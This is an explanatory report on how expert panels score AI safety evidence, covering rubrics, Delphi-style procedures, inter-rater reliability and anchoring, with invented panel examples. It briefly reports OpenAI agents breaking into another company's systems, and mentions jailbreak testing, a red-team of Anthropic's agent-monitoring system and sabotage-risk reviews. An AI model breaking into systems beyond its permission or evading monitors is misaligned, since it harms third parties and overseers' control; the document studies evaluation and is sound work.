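# How expert panels score AI safety evidence and combine their judgements

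## What does a panel do when it rates the safety evidence for an AI model?

A panel that rates AI safety evidence is a group of experts who read the same material about a model and judge how well it supports the claim that the model's risks are acceptable. The material may include test results, trials, documents and written arguments. The experts score it with a rubric, a written list of items to judge that describes what earns each score. A facilitator runs the procedure and the discussion but does not score. Nuclear regulators, food-safety authorities and health economists have long used similar panels. The practice is usually called structured expert elicitation, which means a fixed, recorded procedure for obtaining judgements from experts. People who assess AI models have begun to borrow parts of it.

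### What the panel reads

Dangerous-capability tests usually come first. Developers set the model tasks in fields such as virology or hacking and look for abilities that their safety policies treat as warning signs. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes the purpose in those terms: the tests check for abilities that the developer specified beforehand, and the result feeds into what the developer does next. A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the best out of the model. Careful prompts and access to outside tools can raise a trained model's performance a good deal, which is why the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks for tests at the upper limit of a model's abilities. (Testers call this work elicitation as well, a little confusingly, since what they draw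 out is the model's ability and not an expert's opinion.)

Uplift trials measure something closer to the harm itself, because they compare what people manage with the model's help and without it. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say their group, SecureBio, is moving in this direction, from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it "meaningfully" expands harmful capability.

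Tests of safeguards measure whether a model's protections would stop a determined user, assuming the model could do damage. One of the Risk Reports from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a subsection on universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round a model's protections across many different requests. A good result in such a test applies only where the safeguard is switched on, and the test would not reveal where it is off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons help did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

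Outside reviews can sometimes catch such things, though most have had too little access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces. They describe two exceptions. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems, but they could not query the model involved.

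A developer may combine all this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case can also include expert judgement as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal expert assessment, including Delphi studies, among the types of evidence a developer might offer. A panel's report on one model could therefore be part of the evidence that a later panel reads.

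### Why the results need judges

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 per cent of the questions in a virology exam. To estimate from that score how many more people could now make a dangerous virus, someone has to judge whether the questions resemble the hard steps of the real work, whether a novice would know what to ask, and whether a lack of equipment, materials or laboratory skill would stop the novice anyway.

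Anthropic faced this gap when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic explains that its models had improved on the tests to the point where it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. The scores removed a reason to believe the model would not give such help, without establishing that it would. The company had to judge how to respond, and it switched on stronger protections as a precaution.

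How much a panel relies on judgement depends on the field. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that experts assessing cyberattacks can consult decades of breach reports and databases of known vulnerabilities, while those assessing biological attacks have no comparable record and must reason about events that have not occurred. For biological risk, it treats expert elicitation as the critical source of uplift estimates and recommends that panels include weapons specialists and biodefence practitioners as well as biosecurity experts.

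Specialists also disagree about what the tests leave out. Some safety assessments cite tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that a written answer cannot pass on, as a reason for reassurance. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that this reassurance may be false, and point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success with chemistry does not settle what a novice could do with a virus, but an expert who finds the case persuasive will be more alarmed by a model's high exam score than one who does not.

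Publishing all the safety evidence would not remove the need for experts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them.

### A grade or a probability

A panel may have to judge how good a piece of evidence is, or how likely a claim is to be true. It would naturally grade the evidence on a scale that describes each level, and give the claim a probability. The two judgements can differ. An expert may think the tests were poor and still believe that the model is harmless, perhaps because slightly weaker models have been in public use for a year without trouble.

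The probability is needed because safety cases tend to make yes-or-no claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, take as their example the claim that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A decision-maker who reads that will want to know how far to trust it. They compare the situation to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun and such predictions have failed one time in twenty, the forecaster can say "sunny" and attach 95 per cent confidence. (Confidence in a whole safety case is a harder matter, since it depends on every claim underneath.)

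When experts rate risk in words, readers cannot tell how far apart two ratings are unless the scale defines each one. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. Without definitions, that change could mean the estimate doubled or rose tenfold. A single probability does not show how unsure the expert is about it, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks its experts for a best guess and a confidence interval. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) reminds analysts that they can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

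### The sequence, with an invented panel

The following example is invented. Five experts score the item "the tests drew out the model's full ability" from 0 to 4. A 0 means the tests are no guide to the model's ability, and a 4 means the testers tried every reasonable method and further effort had stopped improving the model's results. The item supports the claim that the model cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and each expert also estimates the probability that this claim is true.

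| Expert | Score | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.99 | The testers used tools and several prompting methods, and nothing obvious is missing. |
| B | 3 | 0.95 | The methods were good, but results were still creeping up when testing stopped. |
| C | 3 | 0.90 | The methods were good, but few of the tasks were long ones. |
| D | 2 | 0.80 | The testers tried only one set of tools. |
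| E | 0 | 0.40 | The logs show that the testers counted refusals as failures. |

Expert E's complaint is serious because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer, so the results could reflect its reluctance. Even so, E gives the claim a probability of 0.40, based on whatever else E knows about models of this type. B and C give the same score but different probabilities.

The table shows the first step, in which experts score privately and give written reasons before seeing each other's answers. The facilitator then prepares a summary of the scores and reasons without names, so everyone can see that somebody gave a 0 and why. In the discussion, the facilitator asks why the scores differ. The experts may have read the item differently, or four of them may never have opened the logs. Each expert then scores again in private and may keep or change the first answer. Aggregation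 combines the revised scores into one result, and a report follows.

Much of the value of a panel's rating depends on what its report includes. Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to cover scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A panel would do well to add the spread of its scores and the reasons of anyone who still disagrees, because a reader who sees only an average won't learn about the refusals.

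A panel can combine its judgements with a formula, or the experts can talk until they settle on a single answer. Here, the plain mean of the five first scores is 2.4, and the mean of the probabilities is about 0.81. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, a task force report on healthcare decisions, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) call the first method mathematical aggregation and the second behavioural aggregation. They warn that seeking consensus can make the group look more certain than its members are, whereas a formula can show disagreement as a wider spread in the result. Their report concerns probability distributions for uncertain quantities, so a panel that grades evidence on a rubric is applying the procedure to a slightly different task.

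Averaging experts' scores reduces noise but not bias. Each score can be treated as the right score plus two errors: one that the whole panel shares, which is bias, and one peculiar to that expert, which is noise. If the individual errors are independent and equally large on average, the noise in the mean of *n* scores is 1/√*n* of the noise in one score, or about 45 per cent for five experts. To see why bias remains, suppose E is right and the item deserves a 0. The other four then all made the same mistake of trusting results in which refusal was mistaken for inability, and adding fifty more experts who trusted those results would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

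The order of the steps is meant to protect the scores from anchoring and groupthink. Anchoring happens when a number or conclusion seen earlier influences a later judgement, as when E sees A's 4 before scoring and gives a higher score as a result. Groupthink happens when members agree because they hold back their doubts, although the evidence has not settled the matter.

### Where the method comes from

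The earliest forerunner is the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described in 1963. Their experts answered in repeated rounds and saw anonymous feedback between rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the line from Delphi to Roger Cooke, who in 1991 formalised the weighting of experts by performance. In his method, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers can check, and the judgements of those who do well get more weight. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which Anca Hanea and colleagues set out in 2017, draws on both methods. Its experts estimate privately, discuss, and revise their estimates privately, and a formula then combines them. The invented panel follows much the same steps.

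### Has anyone done this for a real model?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an example of this full sequence being applied to all the safety evidence for one frontier model. The nearest case is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026. It covers only one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and that section argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models pose a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development.

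METR selected five claims. It graded the reasoning and, where that applied, the presentation of evidence on a described scale (sufficient, significant issues, or critical issues). It recorded separately whether it agreed with each claim. It found significant issues with the reasoning for the central claim of very low risk, but still agreed with the claim. Its agreement rested largely on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of science.

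Much of METR's criticism concerned another exercise in expert judgement, a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey because Opus 4.6 had come close to the ceiling on most of the company's autonomy tests. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so respondents who put the chance at 1 per cent and at 49 per cent would have given the same answer. METR also thought that the heading above the question, which referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", might anchor people towards low answers. Five respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, which METR feared could push answers down, although the summaries it read showed no sign of strong pressure. According to METR (2026), the original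 version of the review also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

The review was careful, but it was not a full panel exercise, because METR published one set of grades as a team, with no separate first scores and no second round. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. An earlier pilot covered a narrower subject, the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) assessed that risk and published its conclusions alongside reviews by an internal team and by METR.

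Other projects follow a procedure closer to this one but don't rate the safety evidence for a model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts ranked AI risks in general. The quantitative risk-modelling project uses the IDEA steps to estimate single quantities, such as how much a given level of capability changes an attacker's chances of success. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written safety policies, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades the companies themselves.

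Cost is probably part of the reason for the gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a specialist workshop, describes expert elicitation as often expensive and slow, and notes that few people know both AI development and the field at risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds little consensus on protocols or scope for outside assessments, or on how to disclose the results. Someone also has to request the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, may request an external review of its risk reports, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

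## Why do experts disagree when they score with the same rubric?

The five invented experts in the previous section read the same test report and gave it scores of 0, 2, 3, 3 and 4. A real panel can disagree just as widely, and the facilitator can do little about it without knowing why. The experts may have read the item differently, know different things, or hold the evidence to different standards. They may also be inconsistent, so that the same person would give the report a different score next week. Clearer wording helps experts who misread the item, but not those who understood it and think the pass mark is too low.

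### Four causes and what to do about them

In its AI and the Future of Skills project, the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI systems could answer questions from its tests of adults and school students. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the project's methods, found that the experts did not agree on what they were judging. Some considered only whether a system could answer those particular questions, while others took the questions as samples of a much broader ability. Both readings are sensible, and a system built to pass the test could succeed under one and fail under the other.

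For later rounds, the project team wrote a guide that explained what the test measured, what made a question hard and how examiners marked the answers, and added sample questions. The experts then understood the task better, though they still needed a discussion to clear up the remaining misunderstandings. But people will read only so much preparatory material when the scoring already takes a long time.

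Experts on a safety panel could also disagree because they interpret the word "novice" differently. One might imagine a biology graduate with access to a university laboratory, while another imagines somebody with no training, and they would then score the same evidence differently. The rubric item should describe the person, the equipment and the time available.

Experts also bring different knowledge. Baret and colleagues suspect that some specialists in language processing had missed recent advances in computer vision, and so scored AI too low on questions with pictures. After the first scores, their project held a three-hour online meeting where people shared references to recent research. In the invented panel, Expert E had read the logs and perhaps nobody else had. The facilitator could send the relevant pages to everyone before the second round.

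Two experts can agree about every fact and still disagree about what standard the evidence must meet. Expert D thought one set of tools was too few for a proper test, while Expert A thought it was enough. Sending them more documents would not resolve this. Whoever commissioned the panel can choose the standard and write it into the rubric, for instance by requiring several sets of tools for a high score. If the standard is in dispute, the report should give each side's scores separately and explain what each side required.

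Experts who share the same knowledge and standards can still disagree because they score inconsistently. After scoring sixty items, an expert may give a 3 to something they would have given a 2 earlier in the day. The facilitator can measure this inconsistency by including a few items twice, spaced well apart. Shorter sessions should reduce it, and averaging the scores of several experts removes much of what remains, since these errors go in both directions.

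Most real disagreements probably have a mixture of causes. When the OECD's experts scored AI on numeracy questions in 2021, their scores diverged, but their written reasons and discussion showed broad agreement about what AI could do. Baret and colleagues attributed the discrepancy mainly to unclear instructions and uneven knowledge. They could draw this conclusion only because they had collected the experts' reasons as well as their scores.

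### How to measure agreement

Inter-rater reliability measures how closely different experts' scores agree. The simplest version is the percentage of scores on which two people agree. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that percentage for a study that rated the public conduct of 16 companies, not the safety evidence for any one model. The researchers split eight commitments that the companies had made to the US government into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 company-indicator pairs. Two of the researchers independently scored every pair, with a source and a quotation for each score.

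The two scorers agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6 per cent. All the authors then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each, so the final scores have no agreement figure of their own.

Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But a raw percentage makes yes-or-no scoring look more consistent than it is, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The companies received about 53 per cent of the available points, and two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed on about 50 per cent of the pairs. On that assumption, the scorers' actual agreement was about halfway between chance and full agreement: (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) is about 0.51. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for scores in categories, corrects for chance in this way.

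Wang and colleagues attribute much of the initial disagreement to vague commitments and to differences in how much detail companies' documents gave. They wrote narrower criteria as disputes came up. For example, a company met the commitment to empower trust and safety teams only if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. They also decided to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Another team might reasonably have refused the point, but a written rule at least leads two scorers to the same decision.

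A scale with more than two levels needs a measure of agreement that treats a one-point gap as less serious than a four-point gap. Two common choices are the intraclass correlation (ICC) and Krippendorff's alpha.

The ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the reports the experts scored. The rest comes from differences between the experts and from random error. If the experts agree completely on each report's score, and the scores differ between reports, the ICC is 1.

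Alpha compares the typical gap between scores for the same report with the typical gap between any two scores in the whole set, whichever reports they belong to. Alpha is 1 when the experts never differ, 0 when their scores for the same report differ as much as random pairs of scores do, and below 0 when they differ more.

In this invented table, each pair of experts scores five reports from 0 to 4. F, G and H scored the same five, and J and K scored a different five.

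| Pair | One expert's scores | The other's scores | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and G | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| F and H | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| J and K | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3 | −0.33 | −0.13 |

The gaps between F's and G's scores are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Squaring these gaps makes large ones count for more, and the average squared gap is 0.4. Among all possible pairs of their ten scores, the average squared gap is 1.33. Alpha for F and G is therefore 1 − 0.4/1.33, or 0.70.

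F and H rank the reports in the same order, but H always scores them two points lower. This would be harmless if the panel wanted only a ranking, and some versions of the ICC are unaffected by a constant gap. The version in the table counts it as disagreement, which is right when the score itself matters. With a pass mark of 3, for example, F passes three of the reports and H passes none.

J and K agree as closely as F and G, with three matches and two misses by one point. But the reports they scored are so similar in quality that these small misses outweigh the real differences, and both measures fall below zero. A low figure can therefore mean that the reports were too alike, so it makes sense to check the raw scores before blaming the experts.

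Averaging raises the reliability of the result. Call the reliability of one rater *r*, so that real differences make up a share *r* of the variation in that rater's scores and error makes up 1 − *r*. In the mean of *k* raters the real differences stay as they were, while independent errors shrink to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the mean is then *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

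*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5, for example, two raters give 0.67 and four give 0.80.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the figures that a careful panel can produce. Psychiatrists rated single AI answers, a much smaller task than judging all the evidence for a model. The researchers wrote prompts in the voice of invented users in distress, with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

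Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated each answer on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description of every level. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, practising on other answers and discussing where their scores differed. Each then scored alone and afterwards gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes.

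| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Alpha | Average scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28, 3.78, 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 |
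| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42, 3.76, 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20, 3.73, 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 | |

Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and all the single-rater figures are well below that. The usual advice is to draw no conclusions from data with an alpha below 0.67.

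The disagreement was also too lopsided to come from random slips. Psychiatrist A scored higher than C in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower in 15 per cent. On boundaries, the factor for how clearly an answer sets out an AI's limits and when to seek professional help, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

One reason the experts disagreed, according to the interviews, is that they looked for different things in an answer. C gave a high grade only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, B considered whether the user would go on to seek help or close the chat, and C paid attention to the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues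 conclude that the experts held coherent clinical outlooks, and that better measurement would not make the experts agree.

That conclusion may go a little too far, because the rubric probably widened the gap between the experts' scores on boundaries. It describes level 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". An answer that has no disclaimer but avoids diagnosis fits only half of that description. Level 4 also has two parts, a clear statement of the AI's role and advice to see a professional when warranted. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer and A on the sensible advice, and the rubric's wording gives some support to each.

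If the rubric had instead included a yes-or-no item on whether the answer contains a disclaimer that it comes from an AI, the three psychiatrists would almost certainly have agreed on it. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the report could then have presented that as a policy dispute in which the facts were settled.

Jafari and colleagues take C's high average harm scores to mean that C saw the most danger, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. But their printed rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm. Unless C read the scale backwards, C saw the least danger of the three, and C's strictness did not extend to harm.

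The averages for harm also range from 3.94 to 4.78, which suggests that most answers were near the safe end of the scale. If so, the psychiatrists were partly in the same position as J and K, and the low reliability on those factors overstates how much they disagreed. This crowding cannot explain the low reliability on boundaries in the same way, because A and C differed there by 1.69 points on average.

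Disagreement also varied with the subject. The researchers measured it by how far the three scores for an answer typically lay from their centre. It was highest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, at 0.602 of a point, followed closely by answers about suicidal thoughts, at 0.598. It was lowest for answers about ADHD, at 0.461. The gap is modest but unwelcome, since the experts agreed least where a bad answer could do the most damage.

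These results come from three psychiatrists, trained in the United States, who scored each answer only once. The researchers therefore could not tell whether each psychiatrist would give the same answer the same score again, and they ask for other panels to repeat the work. A different third psychiatrist might have changed the figures a good deal.

### Would more raters help?

Taking the pooled reliability of one psychiatrist as 0.27, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.53 for three raters and 0.65 for five. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11:

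11 × 0.27 / (1 + 10 × 0.27) = 2.97 / 3.70 = 0.80

For boundaries alone, with a single-rater figure of 0.087, it would take 42 raters. Few panels on AI safety could find or afford 42 suitable people.

Even a panel of that size would solve only part of the problem, because the formula assumes that each new rater is drawn at random and makes errors independent of the others'. That assumption is reasonable for slips and passing moods, but much less so when psychiatrists belong to two camps, one of which requires a disclaimer.

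Suppose half the profession would give an answer a 4 on boundaries and the other half would give it a 2. A large panel would average about 3, which the rubric describes as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still mildly over-directive. Neither half thinks that description fits the answer. The average would also depend on recruitment, because an organiser who happened to invite more of C's colleagues would get a lower score. Adding raters from the same pool of experts makes the average more stable, but it doesn't make it a better description of the answer.

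For such cases, Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they begin, labelling the scores by outlook, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for closer human review. These suggestions would suit a safety panel. If three biosecurity experts score an item 4 because the model refused every request, and two score it 1 because they assume a determined user will get round refusals, a decision-maker needs to know about that assumption.

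### Writing a rubric that experts can share

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, worked out a rubric for the written policies in which AI companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptable. It applies to policies rather than to the evidence for a model, but the problems of design are much the same. It has seven criteria in three groups:

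- effectiveness: credibility and robustness
- adherence: feasibility, compliance and empowerment
- assurance: transparency and external scrutiny

The rubric uses 21 indicators to specify its criteria. Credibility, for example, has three: whether there is a clear causal account of how the policy would keep risks acceptable, whether empirical evidence supports that account, and whether relevant experts find it believable. Graders give a letter for each criterion, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard), using the indicators as guidance. The authors think that grading all 21 indicators separately would often take too long and that a single overall grade would lose too much detail.

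Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, give grades and explain their reasons. A Delphi study adds a workshop between rounds of grading. In an audit, a smaller group gets access to confidential documents and staff. Auditors can learn much more about whether a company follows its policy, but an audit is slow and depends on the company's cooperation.

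The paper illustrates the grades with five hypothetical policies, so it contains no figures on how closely real graders would agree. The following year, a separate project scored companies' real policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

Alaga and colleagues expect some inconsistency, because words such as "robustness" are hard to measure and graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart. Graders can also disagree because each letter grade combines three judgements: how far the policy satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. If a small company worked very hard on a weak policy, one grader could reward the effort while another marks down the result.

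The grading instructions address one likely difference in standards. A high grade for credibility requires good reasons to think that the policy would work, and following current best practice is not enough. Without that instruction, some graders would compare each policy with its rivals, and others would judge it against what is needed for safety.

#### Describe every level

The invented panel's item, "the tests drew out the model's full ability", had descriptions only for 0 and 4, so each expert had to decide what a 2 or a 3 meant. A fuller version could look like this.

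| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 | A fault in the tests makes the results no guide to the model's ability. |
| 1 | The testers used the model as it came, without special prompts or tools. |
| 2 | The testers tried several kinds of prompt, but at most one set of tools. |
| 3 | The testers tried several kinds of prompt and several sets of tools, and results were still improving when they stopped. |
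| 4 | The testers did everything required for a 3, and further effort had stopped improving the results. |

Now the experts have facts to look up. If D is right that the testers used only one set of tools, A cannot give a 4 and neither B nor C can give a 3. If E is right about the refusals, everyone has to give a 0. The new wording also means that one set of tools is never enough for a 3. That is a judgement about standards, and an expert who disagrees with it should be able to object before the scoring starts.

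How a criterion is described can greatly change the scores. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked how AI safety papers deal with uncertainty. In a pilot, nine out of ten papers met a low bar that required a substantive discussion of limitations or remaining risk. In a separate audit, eight papers scored near zero on a stricter principle that required a structured list of uncertainties and numerical statements of the remaining risk. A reader who saw only one of these results would get a very partial view of the field.

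The audit used a rubric with three levels and reached a kappa of 0.79, far higher than any the psychiatrists reached. Navaie treats this as a sign that the instrument is workable, which seems fair for eight papers. Raters can also agree more easily on whether a paper lists uncertainties than on whether an answer is empathetic. A panel that kept only its most reliable items might end up with a rubric that only checks documentation.

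#### Ask one thing at a time

The psychiatrists also seem to have had trouble scoring severity and likelihood of harm separately. These are different ideas, and the rubric gave each its own scale, with percentage bands for likelihood. Yet scores on the two had a correlation of 0.914. Jafari and colleagues think the experts formed one overall impression of the risk and used it for both. Splitting an item into separate scales is useful only if experts can score the parts separately.

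Attaching different evidence to each part can help. In the invented panel, Expert C took off a point because few of the tasks were long. That complaint was about what the tests covered, but the item was about how hard the testers tried. If there were a second item for coverage, C could record the complaint where readers would understand it, and the other experts would have to consider it too.

#### Let experts say that they cannot tell

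In the White House study, a 0 could mean either that the documents scorers found fell short or that they found none. This is defensible for a study of public accountability, but a company with excellent secret security gets the same score as one with no security. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and readers cannot tell from the scores which of them were careless. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies have good reasons for keeping such details private.

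Items that do not apply to a company cause similar confusion. The average score for watermarking was 92.2 per cent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 83.9 per cent.

A panel on safety evidence should therefore record "cannot tell" and "does not apply" separately from numerical scores. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had a "Don't know" option next to their five-point scales, and the OECD's advisers also favoured one. Without such an option, an expert who could not find the logs may choose a 2 because it looks neutral, and readers would assume the expert had examined the tests and found them mediocre.

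#### Agree on the items, then practise

Experts may also disagree about what belongs in the rubric. The Delphi method can help with that before scoring begins. *Evaluation Cards (2026)* includes a systematic review of how people evaluate AI systems. Two reviewers worked on each step because so much of the work depended on judgement. The review's findings were being used in an ongoing Delphi exercise that aimed to find consensus standards for evaluation.

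A panel needs a rule for deciding when its members agree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a fairly strict one for two of its five-point scales, requiring at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be exactly on it. The second condition matters a good deal because, if the median is 3, answers from 2 to 4 are all within one point of it, and they cover three of the five points on the scale.

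Practice scoring tests both the rubric and the experts. A facilitator can give the panel some old test reports, collect each expert's scores and reasons privately, and use the reasons to see why scores differ on any item. If two experts read a phrase differently, the facilitator rewrites it. If they apply different standards, whoever commissioned the panel has to choose one standard or accept separate scores.

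The psychiatrists' session covered eight scales in 90 minutes, and A and C still left with incompatible rules about disclaimers. More time might have exposed the difference, but Jafari and colleagues are wary of long sessions because experts who talk until they think alike no longer give independent judgements. Practising on material outside the real assessment reduces that risk, provided the experts discuss only what the words mean and remain free to disagree about the evidence.

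The panel can also use the practice scores to check which items it can safely average. Jafari and colleagues recommend calculating reliability for each factor before choosing how to combine the scores, because a pooled figure can hide low reliability on a single factor. Their pooled reliability was 0.269, about three times the figure for the boundaries factor.

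## Why should experts score alone first, and how is anchoring reduced?

Averaging scores doesn't remove errors that experts share, so a panel loses much of its value if its experts have all heard a senior colleague's opinion before writing down their own. Having them score alone first prevents this copying. It doesn't correct mistakes they already make or pick up from the documents, so the facilitator also has to consider what they read and in what order.

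### What shared errors cost

Suppose every expert's error has the same variance, *s*², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation *c*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To find the variance of the sum of *n* errors, add *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *cs*², because each expert pairs with each of the others. The mean is the sum divided by *n*, so its variance is that total divided by *n*²:

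(*s*²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

When *c* is 0, the formula reduces to *s*²/*n*, the variance for independent experts. With seven experts and a correlation of 0.3, the bracket equals 2.8, so the variance is 2.8 times as large as for seven independent experts. The panel is therefore equivalent to 7/2.8, or 2.5, independent experts. The table gives the equivalent number of independent experts for other panels.

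| Experts on the panel | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.3 | *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*c* independent experts, or about 3.3 at a correlation of 0.3. Three experts at a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to seven at 0.3. An organiser with a small budget may therefore do better to add one person from a different background than four more colleagues of people already on the list. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend recruiting people who vary in knowledge, experience, age and gender, as rough stand-ins for different ways of thinking. They add that credentials and peer recommendations do not predict how well someone judges uncertain facts.

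Shared errors are also hard to see, because they make the experts agree. In the seven-expert example, the variance among the scores would be about 0.7*s*² on average. Calculating the standard error of the mean from that spread would give 0.32*s* instead of the true 0.63*s*, making the panel look about twice as precise as it is.

Experts' errors can be correlated before anybody speaks. Colleagues from one employer have often read the same papers and trust the same methods. A briefing can omit an awkward detail for the whole panel. A training session that settles what "novice" means removes noise, but if the trainer also remarks that exam-style tests usually exaggerate a model's ability, everybody takes that belief into the scoring. A busy panel may also rely on the developer's summary. If the four invented experts who missed the refusals had all read a summary that omitted the logs, their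 four scores would provide little more evidence than one.

A panel can't calculate *c* from its scores on a single item, since it would need to know the right answer, but the experts' written reasons give a hint. If five of seven experts cite the same paragraph of the summary, the facilitator should treat their agreement as weak evidence.

### Experiments on anchoring

*Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in groups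 that started from 10 and 45 in groups that started from 65, so a meaningless number had moved the answers by 20 points. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

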